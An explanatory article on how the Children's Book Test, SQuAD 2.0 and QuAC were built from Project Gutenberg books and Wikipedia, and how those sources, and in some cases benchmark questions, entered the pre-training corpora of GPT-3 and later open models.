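# Benchmarks Made from Wikipedia and Public-Domain Books: How the Children's Book Test, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC Became Contaminated

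## Test sets, training data and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare machine-learning models. In a reading-comprehension benchmark, each item is a passage with a question about it. Three such benchmarks are the Children's Book Test (2015), SQuAD 2.0 (the second version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, 2018) and QuAC (Question Answering in Context, 2018). The passages in the Children's Book Test come from children's books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. The passages in SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC come from Wikipedia.

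Language models learn from very large collections of text, much of it copied from the internet. These collections include many of the books and articles used to make benchmarks. Contamination is the presence of benchmark material in a model's training data. The material may be a passage alone or a question with its answer, and the reliability of a test score depends partly on which it is.

### Benchmarks and their splits

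In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes the basic method as splitting the data in two, letting model builders do anything they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the test part. Such benchmarks have become the main way to evaluate machine-learning models. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm now rests largely on whether it beats the previous best score.

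A test is meant to predict how a model will perform on future material, so its items have to be new to the model. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* define generalization error as the expected loss on a random future example. A test set held out of training gives an estimate of this error, but items from the training set do not, because a model can do well on them by storing their answers. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, trained a simple statistical model on part of the dataset's first version. It scored 91.7 out of 100 on the questions it had trained on and 51.0 on questions it had not, and only the lower score is evidence of how it would handle a new question.

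Most benchmarks also have a third part, the development set, because researchers rarely test a model just once. A University of Cambridge course handout, *dataset splits*, gives the example of a researcher with 1,000 items, 900 for training and 100 for testing. An existing method gets 68% of the test items right and the researcher's own method gets 64%. The researcher could keep changing settings and retesting until the new method comes out ahead. On 100 items the gap is only four answers, so a few lucky changes might close it without any real improvement. To avoid this, researchers can try out changes on the development set and leave the test set until the end, ideally using it only once.

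Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues divided SQuAD by article, with 80% of the articles for training and 10% each for development and testing, so that questions about one article could not appear in more than one split. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, kept the same partition for SQuAD 2.0, which has 442 training articles, 35 development articles and 28 test articles. For the Children's Book Test, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *The Goldilocks Principle*, assigned 98 books to training, five to development and five to testing before they made any questions. SQuAD's creators also kept the test set hidden, while anyone could download the training and development sets with their answers.

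### Scoring an answer

Each item in the Children's Book Test offers ten candidate words, and the score is the share of items answered correctly. Random guessing gets about 10%.

In SQuAD and QuAC, the answer is a stretch of words from the passage, called an answer span, rather than a choice from a list of candidates. A model may pick a span slightly longer or shorter than the reference answer. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

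Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and a model gives the five-word answer "movement of the monsoon trough", a pair of answers that Rajpurkar and colleagues mention as a typical disagreement between human readers. The exact-match score is 0. For F1, the article drops out, which leaves four words in the model's answer. Two of the four are in the reference, so precision is 2/4, or 0.5. Both words of the reference are in the model's answer, so recall is 2/2, or 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

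F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

When a question has several reference answers, the best-matching one counts. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions, usually multiplied by 100.

SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that cannot be answered from the passage. A model gets full marks on these for declining to answer and zero for anything else. Of the 8,862 test questions, 4,332 are unanswerable, so a system that always declines scores 48.9. A score in the sixties is only about 11 to 21 points higher.

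QuAC contains more than 100,000 questions in over 14,000 conversations about Wikipedia articles, according to *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025). *QuAC* (2018), which introduced the dataset, reports that answers average over 14 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 3.2 in SQuAD. Two sensible readers will seldom choose exactly the same span when answers are that long, so F1 is more informative than exact match.

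### Pre-training on web text

Early systems learned to answer SQuAD questions mainly from SQuAD itself. Wang and Jiang (2016), in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, trained a neural network on its 87,599 training questions. The network used ready-made numerical representations of words, which they left unchanged, and learned everything else from those questions and their passages. It reached an F1 of 70.3. If the test articles were not in the training split, such a system had almost no chance to learn from them.

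In pre-training, a large language model learns to predict each token in a large body of text, the pre-training corpus, from the tokens before it. As *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains, training reduces the sum of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where P is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity, a common measure of success at this task, is the exponential of the average of −log P per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Because the text needs no labels, any text will do, and developers have therefore collected as much of it as they could.

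OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). Its corpus included filtered web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. Corpora have grown since then. The open web corpus RedPajama-v2 holds about 30 trillion tokens (*UltraX*, 2026), about 100 times as many as GPT-3 trained on.

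After pre-training, developers can put a model to a benchmark in two ways. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on the benchmark's training split. Or they can leave the model as it is and describe the task in its prompt. In zero-shot testing the prompt contains an instruction and no worked examples. One-shot testing adds one example and few-shot testing adds several, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's case. Brown and colleagues took these examples from a benchmark's training split where it had one, but the model's parameters did not change in response to them. They reported the following F1 scores:

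| System | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned system at the time | 93.0 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 59.5 | 41.5 |
| GPT-3, one-shot | 65.4 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 69.8 | 44.3 |

GPT-3 was far behind the best fine-tuned systems, but its few-shot score on SQuAD 2.0 was slightly above the 66.3 that Rajpurkar and colleagues had obtained two years earlier from the best system they trained on the benchmark. Such a result is interesting because the model supposedly had no practice at the task beyond the prompt, but whether that is true depends on what was in the pre-training corpus. The same problem can also affect fine-tuned systems, since by 2020 the leading ones were generally pre-trained too.

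Pre-training thus undid the older tests' assumption that separate splits would keep test data out of training, because a benchmark's creators could not control what later models trained on. SQuAD 2.0's 28 test articles are separate from its 442 training articles, but all of them come from Wikipedia, so a corpus that includes Wikipedia can easily contain both groups. *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that training and test data were easy to separate in traditional language processing, and that web-scale training has made this very difficult. The risk of contamination is greater when a benchmark and a corpus draw on the same web sources.

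The problem is made worse because the people who evaluate a model are often not the people who trained it, and many developers keep their corpora secret. Hardt concludes that evaluators neither know nor control what data a model has trained on. He also notes that machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet for everyone to use, although statistical theory had called for keeping them locked away. Al-Lawati and colleagues now consider it "nearly inevitable" that benchmark samples end up in pre-training corpora.

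### Passage overlap and question-and-answer leakage

There are generally two routes by which a benchmark gets into a web corpus, according to Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Its makers may have built it from text that was already online, or someone may have uploaded the finished benchmark, for instance to a site for sharing code. The two routes can leave different things in the corpus. An invented item shows how:

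> **Passage:** The Harrow Bridge opened in 1874. Its builder, Ada Finch, had earlier designed the town's waterworks.
> **Question:** Who designed the waterworks?
> **Answer:** Ada Finch

Passage overlap occurs when a corpus contains the encyclopedia article the passage comes from, but not the question or answer as a test item. A model trained on that corpus may have learned facts about Ada Finch that could help it, but it has had no chance to memorize a reply to this question. Question-and-answer leakage occurs when the corpus also contains the question and its answer side by side. A model could then reproduce the answer without using the passage.

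Other researchers make much the same distinction under other names. Dodge and colleagues distinguish "input" contamination from "input-and-label" contamination. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, use the terms "raw text" and "annotation" contamination, and give datasets built on Wikipedia as an example of the former. They consider an experiment worthless if the training data included the annotations of the test split. Exposure to the annotations of the training or development split is less damaging, because the model can still be compared with others that used those splits, but its results cannot be called zero-shot or few-shot.

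A test's passages and questions can appear in a corpus at very different rates. Dodge and colleagues searched C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens made from a single snapshot of the web, for items from QNLI, a test built from Wikipedia in which a model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They found exact matches for 53.6% of the test sentences and 1.8% of the questions. These were the highest and lowest rates among all the test inputs they checked. A single contamination figure for QNLI is therefore of little use unless it specifies which part of the item it covers.

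The two kinds of contamination are nearly the same for cloze questions, which are made by deleting a word from a text and asking for the missing word. If the invented item asked for the missing word in "had earlier designed the town's ____", the original article would supply the answer. The Children's Book Test uses cloze questions. Each item gives 20 consecutive sentences from a book and then the 21st with one word removed, so any complete copy of the book contains the full sentence, including the answer. A model that has memorized the sentence hardly needs the item's list of ten candidates, which the book doesn't include.

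Confirming that a benchmark was contaminated does not show how much the contamination changed the score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures this effect using 2,048 four-choice programming tasks whose correct choices were arbitrary and impossible to work out. For each of two language models, Singh trained one copy on the answers to half the tasks and another copy on the answers to the other half, then compared the two copies task by task. Copies that had not trained on a task's answer got about 25% right, the rate expected from guessing. Exposure to the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. This exposure was fairly heavy, at 64 training examples per answer, and the material amounted to an answer key. The results are evidence about question-and-answer leakage and do not estimate the effect of training on a passage alone.

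In May 2020, Brown and colleagues checked GPT-3's training data for benchmark material. They found almost all of the Children's Book Test in the data and dropped the test because they could not reliably extract a clean subset. A search for runs of words shared with the training data flagged more than 90% of the examples in SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC, but they kept the scores for both. In every overlap they inspected, the training data contained the source text but not the questions and answers. The source text reveals the answers to the Children's Book Test, but provides at most background knowledge for SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC.

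## How the three benchmarks were made from public text

GPT-3's training data contained different parts of the three benchmarks because they were made in different ways. A computer program made the Children's Book Test by cutting up existing books, and nobody wrote questions for it. SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC combine passages copied from Wikipedia with questions written by crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks.

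### The Children's Book Test

Hill and colleagues at Facebook AI Research wanted to know whether language models use text from several sentences earlier. Average perplexity measures this poorly because it counts every word, so it depends mostly on frequent ones such as prepositions and articles. Names and nouns are rarer but carry more of the meaning. The researchers therefore made separate questions for four classes of word: named entities (such as people and places), common nouns, verbs and prepositions. They chose children's books because their clear stories make the role of earlier events easier to see.

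The program that made the Children's Book Test turned 108 Project Gutenberg books into 20-sentence passages, each followed by a sentence with one word missing. It used language-processing software to find words of the required class to delete, then picked nine wrong answers at random from words of the same class in the passage. This produced 669,343 training questions, 8,000 development questions and 10,000 test questions (2,500 for each class). Test passages average 445 words.

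One example in the Children's Book Test comes from L. M. Montgomery's short story *Why Mr. Cropper Changed His Mind* (1902). Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher, Esther Maxwell, that the Cropper boys may give her trouble because their father objects to women teachers. She then meets Mr. Cropper and is relieved to find him polite. The 21st sentence is "She thought that Mr. ____ had exaggerated matters a little", and the candidates are Baxter, Cropper, Esther, course, fingers, manner, objection, opinion, right and spite. The list includes common nouns because the passage has fewer than ten named entities.

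The word "Mr." leaves Baxter and Cropper as the only sensible choices. To choose between them, a reader has to remember who gave the warning. Cropper appears four times in the passage and Baxter once, so picking the most frequent candidate gives the wrong answer. Across the test set, that rule got 33.5% of the named-entity questions right.

Project Gutenberg's copy of the story and a separate copy on Faded Page, a Canadian ebook site, both contain the sentence with "Baxter" in place. The Faded Page copy gives the boys' ages as "13 and 14", while Project Gutenberg and the benchmark both have "Thirteen and fourteen". The benchmark's text differs from Project Gutenberg's mainly in spacing, because the program separated punctuation from words and split "can't" into "ca n't". A model could learn the answer from either copy, so removing only Project Gutenberg's copy from a corpus would not keep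 the answer out.

To find out how much the passage helps, Hill and colleagues gave a tenth of the test questions to 15 native English speakers. Some saw only the incomplete sentence, while others also saw the 20 sentences before it. The table compares the share they answered correctly with the best model's score for each class of word.

| Deleted word | Humans, sentence only | Humans, with passage | Best model |
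|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 0.520 | 0.816 | 0.666 |
| Common noun | 0.644 | 0.816 | 0.630 |
| Verb | 0.716 | 0.828 | 0.818 |
| Preposition | 0.676 | 0.708 | 0.806 |

The passage raised human accuracy by about 30 percentage points on named entities but only three on prepositions, which people can mostly guess from the words next to the gap. The best models on verbs and prepositions were LSTMs, neural networks that process text one word at a time. On named entities, an LSTM scored 0.408 without the passage and 0.418 with it, so it hardly used the passage. The 0.666 came from a memory network, which stores a short stretch of text around each mention of a candidate and finds the stretch that best matches the incomplete sentence.

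A high score on named entities was therefore the main evidence that a model could use a long passage. Memorizing the book undermines this evidence more directly than any other.

The researchers trained their LSTMs on the running text of the 98 training books, about 5.5 million words, because this worked much better than training on the questions made from them. GPT-3's pre-training also used running text, but far more of it, and that text could include the ten books held out for development and testing.

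Disguising the names might have weakened this link. A similar dataset made from CNN news articles anonymizes all its named entities so that models cannot apply outside knowledge about them. Hill and colleagues did not do this because they wanted to encourage models that combine background knowledge with the text. That was a reasonable aim in 2015, but their decision left the book's sentences intact apart from the deleted word.

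### SQuAD 1.1

A program can make huge numbers of cloze questions, but these are unlike the questions people normally ask. In 2016 Rajpurkar and colleagues argued that a passage merely suggests the answer to a cloze question, and they wanted questions whose answers followed from the passage. They ranked English Wikipedia's articles by PageRank, a measure of importance based on links between pages, and drew 536 at random from the top 10,000. After they discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, they had 23,215 paragraphs on subjects ranging from pop stars to abstract concepts.

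Crowdworkers in the United States and Canada then wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the answers in the text. Their instructions were to use their own words, and the website disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph. One paragraph, from an article on precipitation, describes how water vapor condenses and "falls under gravity". A worker wrote a new question, "What causes precipitation to fall?", and highlighted "gravity" in Wikipedia's text as the answer.

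The researchers compared 192 questions from the development set with the article sentences that contained their answers. Every question differed from its sentence in vocabulary or grammar, but many of the differences were small. For instance, one question used "called" where the article used "referred to as". Wikipedia does not contain these questions, but it often contains statements close to them.

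The first release of SQuAD had 107,785 questions with answers, and version 1.1, on which SQuAD 2.0 builds, has 107,702. Other workers supplied at least two more answers for each question in the development and test sets. The researchers estimated human performance at 86.8 F1 by comparing these answers with one another. Their own statistical model scored 51.0.

Cost helps explain why the creators copied the passages and commissioned only the questions. Workers received $9 an hour and had about four minutes per paragraph, so questions for all 23,215 paragraphs would cost around $14,000, before the extra answers. The passages were free and, because they came from an encyclopedia, already varied and mostly well written. Commissioning that many original paragraphs would have been a much larger job.

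### SQuAD 2.0

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its passage, so a model could do well by picking the span that seemed most related to the question, without checking whether it was the answer. By 2018 some systems had passed the human exact-match score, although other research showed that distracting sentences could still mislead models. Rajpurkar and colleagues responded by adding 53,775 questions that the passages do not answer. They reused the paragraphs and most of the questions from SQuAD 1.1.

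The new questions also came from crowdworkers, who saw a whole article and, for inspiration, its SQuAD 1.1 questions. For each paragraph, they wrote up to five questions that could not be answered from it. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. Otherwise, a model could have easily spotted many unanswerable questions, such as one asking for a company when the paragraph mentions none.

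A paragraph from the article on the Endangered Species Act shows what the workers did. It lists conservation measures that followed an earlier law, including a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and says these later laws cost society little and met little opposition. One worker asked "Which laws faced significant opposition?" and gave "later laws" as the plausible wrong answer. That phrase is in the paragraph, but the paragraph says the opposite about those laws. Another question was "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", with "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the wrong answer. The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act is a different law.

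Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of the unanswerable questions in the development set. In 21, the worker had changed a name, number or date. Another 20 used a word with the opposite meaning to one in the passage, such as a question about the decline of rainforests where the passage describes their spread. Seven were mistakes, because the passage contained the answers.

In 24 others, the passage did not contain the information. One of these asks who discovered *Y. pestis*, the plague bacterium, but its passage mentions only later research on the Black Death. A model may have learned in pre-training that Alexandre Yersin discovered it, but it gets no credit for that answer. The correct response depends on what the passage leaves out, which no encyclopedia article records. Pre-training can even make the model more likely to give the wrong response.

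The researchers dropped development and test articles for which they had no unanswerable questions, which left these splits:

| Split | Articles | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 442 | 86,821 | 43,498 | 130,319 |
| Development | 35 | 5,928 | 5,945 | 11,873 |
| Test | 28 | 4,530 | 4,332 | 8,862 |

Humans scored 89.5 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, based on a majority vote among several workers per question. The best of the three systems that the researchers trained scored 66.3. The same type of system had scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1, so the new questions widened the gap with humans from 5.4 points to 23.2. When systems answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong answer that the question's writer had marked.

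The unanswerable questions that people wrote were harder for the best system than those made automatically. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried two automatic methods, pairing a question with another paragraph from its article and swapping words in an existing question. The best system scored 83.0 and 89.6 on the two automatic versions, but 67.6 on the development set with human-written questions.

### QuAC

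The people who wrote SQuAD's questions could see the passage and usually knew the answer before they asked. QuAC's creators thought this made answers too easy to find by matching words or recognizing a simple paraphrase, so the person asking QuAC's questions cannot see the passage.

*QuAC* describes a conversation between two crowdworkers, a "student" and a "teacher", about one section of a Wikipedia article. The student sees the section's title and the article's first paragraph, and asks questions to learn as much as possible about the section. The teacher can read the section and replies by selecting a continuous span of up to 30 tokens from it or by marking the question unanswerable. The teacher also marks whether the reply amounts to a yes or a no and whether the topic is worth pursuing. The conversation ends after twelve answered questions, after more than two unanswerable ones, or when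 either worker stops.

In one QuAC conversation, the section is "Origin & History" from the article on Daffy Duck. The student asks about the character's origin, and the teacher selects a span saying that he first appeared in *Porky's Duck Hunt*. The student then asks "What was he like in that episode?", and the teacher selects "assertive, unrestrained, combative". When the student asks whether he was the star, the teacher marks the reply as a no and selects a span that describes him as little more than an unnamed bit player. The student then asks who the star was. The teacher marks this question as having no answer because the section doesn't say, though many readers would guess Porky Pig from the title.

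The second question makes sense only after the first answer, since "that episode" refers back to *Porky's Duck Hunt*. This is typical of the benchmark. In a sample of 100 questions, each from a different conversation, 86 could not be understood without the article's subject or earlier turns. Just over half asked for something other than a simple fact. A student might ask what someone's childhood was like rather than for a date of birth. Wikipedia contains the material for the answers but not the conversation needed to understand these questions.

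QuAC used a narrower range of articles than SQuAD. Early trials suggested that people need less background knowledge to ask good questions about a person, so the researchers searched Wikipedia by category for people of varied backgrounds. They kept articles with at least 100 incoming links, used a database of named entities to remove subjects that were not people, and then filtered the sections by length and structure. They acknowledge that these steps favored entertainers. The link requirement also favored well-known people, and other websites are more likely to discuss them or copy their articles.

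The full QuAC dataset has 13,594 conversations and 98,407 questions, which its creators and others often round to 14,000 and 100,000. The three splits add up to slightly less, 13,569 conversations and 98,275 questions. The *Dataset Card for Question Answering in Context* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, says the conversations cover 8,854 sections of 3,611 articles. About 20% of the questions have no answer in the section.

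No section appears in more than one QuAC split, but QuAC's creators do not report keeping whole articles in a single split, as SQuAD's creators did. A system could therefore train on one section of a biography and be tested on another. This kind of overlap came from the benchmark's design, not from web corpora.

Each development and test question in QuAC has five reference answers, which often disagree. In a conversation about the baseball pitcher Satchel Paige, the student asked what position he played. The teacher selected a clause about how Paige had matured as a pitcher. Other workers, answering later, chose "Pitching", "Pitching for" and "fastball". All of these words are in the Wikipedia article, but only QuAC records that they count as answers to that question. A model that had memorized the article would still have to work out which words the workers would choose.

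On QuAC's test set, humans scored 81.1 F1 and the best model scored 60.1. These figures leave out about a tenth of the questions, because people agreed too little on the answers for the scores to be meaningful. The best model was given the two previous questions and answers. A version without them scored 50.2, which confirms that the questions depend on the earlier conversation. Always replying that there was no answer scored only 22.5, compared with 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0.

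### Published and hidden splits

The benchmarks also differ in what their creators published. Facebook offered the whole Children's Book Test for download. Hugging Face's *Children’s Book Test (CBT)*, a later copy, includes all three splits with their answers and the full text of the 108 books, so anyone who downloads it gets the test questions together with the uncut sentences that answer them. The licence is the GNU Free Documentation License, which permits copying. Project Gutenberg's own terms also allow people in the United States to copy, share and adapt a book that is out of copyright there, with almost no restrictions.

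SQuAD's test set stayed hidden. Stanford University's SQuAD website offers the other two splits under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA 4.0, which lets others copy and adapt the data if they give credit and keep the same terms. To get a test score, researchers have to submit their model, and the organizers run it on the hidden questions. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang reported in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (2017) that more than 17 teams had submitted executable code within a year of SQuAD's release.

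QuAC also has public training and development sets and a hidden test set. Its licence is less clear, because a copy of the *QuAC* website gives CC BY-SA 4.0 while Hugging Face lists the MIT licence. Both licences allow people to redistribute the data.

Hiding a test set protects its questions and answers, but not passages that are already on Wikipedia. The development set is public, and it is all that researchers have if they score a model without submitting it. SQuAD 2.0's development set was particularly exposed because its answerable questions came from SQuAD 1.1's development set and had been public since 2016. Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, a website for browsing the data, also lists all 35 development articles by name, including "Oxygen", "Black Death" and "Prime number".

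The table below shows where each part of an item came from and who could obtain it. "Copied" means the words were already in the book or article, and "new" means someone produced the material for the benchmark.

| | Children's Book Test | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Copied from a book | Copied from Wikipedia | Copied from Wikipedia |
| Question | Copied, with one word deleted | New | New |
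| Answer | Copied: the deleted word | Words copied, choice of span new | Words copied, choice of span new; yes/no label new |
| "No answer" label | None | New | New |
| Training split | Public with answers | Public with answers | Public with answers |
| Development split | Public with answers | Public with answers | Public with answers |
| Test split | Public with answers | Hidden | Hidden |

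## How the same books and articles entered training corpora

Language model developers and benchmark makers wanted books and encyclopedia articles for much the same reasons. The text was free, varied and mostly well written. In 2016, researchers could still pick their training books from a catalogue and leave out the ones in the test. Leaving them out became much harder once developers began to train on large parts of the web.

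### BookTest

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2016), in *Embracing data abundance*, argued that research on reading comprehension relied on needlessly small datasets. Training a model on the Children's Book Test took only about two hours. They therefore applied Hill and colleagues' procedure to far more of Project Gutenberg, using 10,507 books for questions about named entities and 3,555 for questions about common nouns. They left out questions about verbs and prepositions because those depend less on the passage. The resulting dataset, BookTest, has 14,140,825 training questions, more than 60 times as many as the Children's Book Test has for these two word types.

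Bajgar and colleagues took their new training text from the same library as the test books, so those books could easily have ended up in the training set. To prevent this, they removed all editions of the ten books that Hill and colleagues had set aside for development and testing. They could do so because there were so few books to remove and all the new text came from one catalogued library.

They then trained their own system on both datasets and tested it on the original questions. The scores below are for ensembles, which average the predictions of several models.

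| Training data | Named entities | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, best ensemble | 71.0% | 68.9% |
| BookTest | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| Humans, with passage | 81.6% | 81.6% |

The extra books raised accuracy by 7.4 points on named entities and 14.8 on common nouns. Other groups' new model designs, trained on the original data, had beaten the same ensembles by at most 1.0 and 2.1 points. The gain came from the amount of text rather than a better choice of books. When Bajgar and colleagues cut BookTest down to the size of the original training set, accuracy on the original test was around 10% lower than with the original training data.

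The human scores may have been too low. Bajgar et al. gave ten colleagues, none of them native English speakers, 100 development questions that their ensemble had got wrong. The colleagues correctly answered 66% of the named-entity questions and 82% of the common-noun questions.

BookTest shows that training on thousands of similar books helps a model on the Children's Book Test even when the test books are not among them. If a later model trained on a large book collection that included the test books, its score would combine this legitimate benefit with any benefit from training on the answers.

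### WebText

OpenAI built a training corpus called WebText for its 2019 model GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues explain that they first considered Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but found that much of it was of poor quality. Checking pages by hand would have cost too much, so they relied on votes from the discussion site Reddit instead. They collected every page linked in a Reddit post with a score of at least three. From the resulting 45 million links, they extracted slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

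Radford and colleagues then removed all Wikipedia documents. Wikipedia was a good source of text, but it was also "a common data source for other datasets", including SQuAD and QuAC, and training on it could have made test results harder to interpret.

### GPT-3's mixture

OpenAI reversed this decision a year later. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues combined filtered pages from Common Crawl with four sources they considered better: an enlarged WebText, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. They did not sample these sources in proportion to their size.

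| Source | Passes over the data | Share of training mix | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 |
| Filtered Common Crawl | 0.44 | 60% | 410 |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 |

A pass is one complete reading of a source. As GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, the number of passes should be:

passes = share of mix × 300 billion / tokens in source

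For Wikipedia this gives 0.03 × 300 / 3 = 3.0. The published figure is 3.4, and rounding can account for the difference. (For WebText2 the formula gives about 3.5 instead of 2.9, which is too large a gap for rounding to explain.)

GPT-3 therefore trained on the average Wikipedia article 3.4 times. Because training went through a whole source before repeating it, every article appeared three times and about 40% appeared a fourth time. A page from the filtered Common Crawl data had less than a 50% chance of appearing at all. Wikipedia made up only 0.6% of the available tokens, but GPT-3 trained on its articles nearly eight times as often as on the Common Crawl pages. Brown and colleagues accepted that this repetition might cause a little overfitting, in which a model learns particular texts too closely, in exchange for better data.

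Much less is known about the books. Brown and colleagues call Books1 and Books2 "two internet-based books corpora". They give no titles or websites and do not say whether either collection came from Project Gutenberg, so it is impossible to work out how often GPT-3 was trained on a book from the Children's Book Test. A book would have appeared in training 1.9 times on average if it was in Books1 and 0.43 times if it was in Books2, and copies in the web data could have raised either number.

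### Copies elsewhere on the web

A text can also enter a corpus without anyone choosing it if other websites have copied it. WebText had no separate collection of books, but Radford and colleagues found that it contained Rudyard Kipling's *The Jungle Book*, one of the five test books in the Children's Book Test. Presumably someone on Reddit had linked to a copy on Project Gutenberg or another site. Similarly, removing Wikipedia's own pages from a corpus does not remove copies of its articles on other sites.

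The filter that Brown and colleagues applied to Common Crawl probably favored such copies. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts documents into two groups, to tell good text from ordinary web text. Its examples of good text came from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of web books, and its examples of ordinary text came from unfiltered Common Crawl. The classifier judged a document by the words in it and gave it a score, *s*. Brown and colleagues then drew a random number for each document and kept the document if the number was greater than 1 − *s*. With the distribution they used, a document's chance of being kept was:

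P(keep) = 1 / (2 − *s*)⁹

A document with a score of 1 always stayed in the corpus. The chance of staying was 42% for a score of 0.9, under 3% for a score of 0.5 and 0.2% for a score of 0. Brown and colleagues chose this method over a fixed cutoff so that the corpus would keep some documents unlike the good examples.

Another website's copy of a Wikipedia article has almost the same words as the original, so the filter should have scored it close to 1. A copy of a novel should also have scored high, particularly if the novel was among the web books. The filter and the removal of duplicates together reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, so pages that scored well made up a much larger share of what was left. Brown and colleagues did not measure how the filter treated benchmark passages, but it is fairly safe to infer from its design that it favored them.

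Removing duplicates does not solve the problem, because it is meant to leave one copy of each text. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues removed near-duplicates within each source and also removed WebText's documents from Common Crawl. They describe no similar step for Wikipedia or the books, so the training data may have included some articles in both Common Crawl and the Wikipedia collection.

### Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg in recent corpora

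Many training corpora are kept secret, so the best evidence about current practice comes from open projects. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text and Comma, a model trained on it. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a much smaller training run that outsiders can audit. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara et al., 2026) presents a family of Japanese models that also trained on a great deal of English. The table shows how many passes each model made over the two sources in pre-training.

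| Model | Wikipedia | Project Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.4 | Not disclosed |
| Comma v0.1-1T | About 6, with related sites | About 1 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.7, with Wikibooks | No separate source |
| OPEN-1B | No separate source | No separate source |
| LLM-jp-4 | About 3.7, with Wikibooks | About 3.7 |

Comma relied on Wikipedia the most. Wikipedia and its sister sites supplied 8.6% of its training mix, compared with 0.5% from Project Gutenberg. A second version of Comma was trained on the whole mix twice, so its training went through Wikipedia about twelve times. The corpus also contains instruction data made from SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC, including the questions.

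Old books could enter the Common Pile by several routes. Kandpal and colleagues used Project Gutenberg, more than 130,000 scanned books published before 1929, and a similar number from the Library of Congress. They treated two documents as duplicates if more than 90% of their 20-grams (runs of 20 words) matched. But scanning software misreads words, and one misread word can change 20 of these runs. A scanned copy with an error in every 200 words or so could therefore go undetected as a duplicate, even if the corpus already had Project Gutenberg's clean copy.

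For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues gave Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg a sampling weight of 8, the highest they used. English web pages received a weight of 4, 1 or 0, depending on how educational a classifier judged them to be. Over 10.5 trillion tokens, a weight of 8 means about 3.7 passes through each source, close to the number GPT-3 made through Wikipedia. The number for Wikipedia may be higher in LLM-jp-4, because the list of English sources includes it twice at that weight. They chose the weights by comparing small training runs on Japanese tasks, so their choice is weak evidence that the English books and articles improve a model's English.

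*Olmo 3* gives Wikipedia far less weight. Wikipedia and Wikibooks, a site for free textbooks, make up 0.04% of the pre-training mix, and the model was trained on only about two thirds of their text. Its developers reasoned that small sources have little effect in a run of nearly six trillion tokens and are more useful in a shorter stage afterwards. Web pages supplied 76% of the mix. The developers first removed duplicates, which cut the number of web documents by three quarters, and then repeated the best pages up to seven times. A copy of a Wikipedia article on another site, if it was among the best pages, could therefore have appeared in training more often than the article in the Wikipedia collection.

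For the later stage of training, the developers had another language model write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages, under rules modeled on the instructions given to people who write reading-comprehension datasets. Olmo 3 trained on 3 billion tokens of this material, more than the 2.5 billion that came directly from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. In a trial run, the new questions raised scores on a group of question-answering tests by nearly two points, and SQuAD was among the tests that improved. This material trained the model directly for tests like SQuAD, on passages from the same encyclopedia. It did not leak the benchmarks' own questions and answers, because the questions were new and a filter removed matches with benchmark questions.

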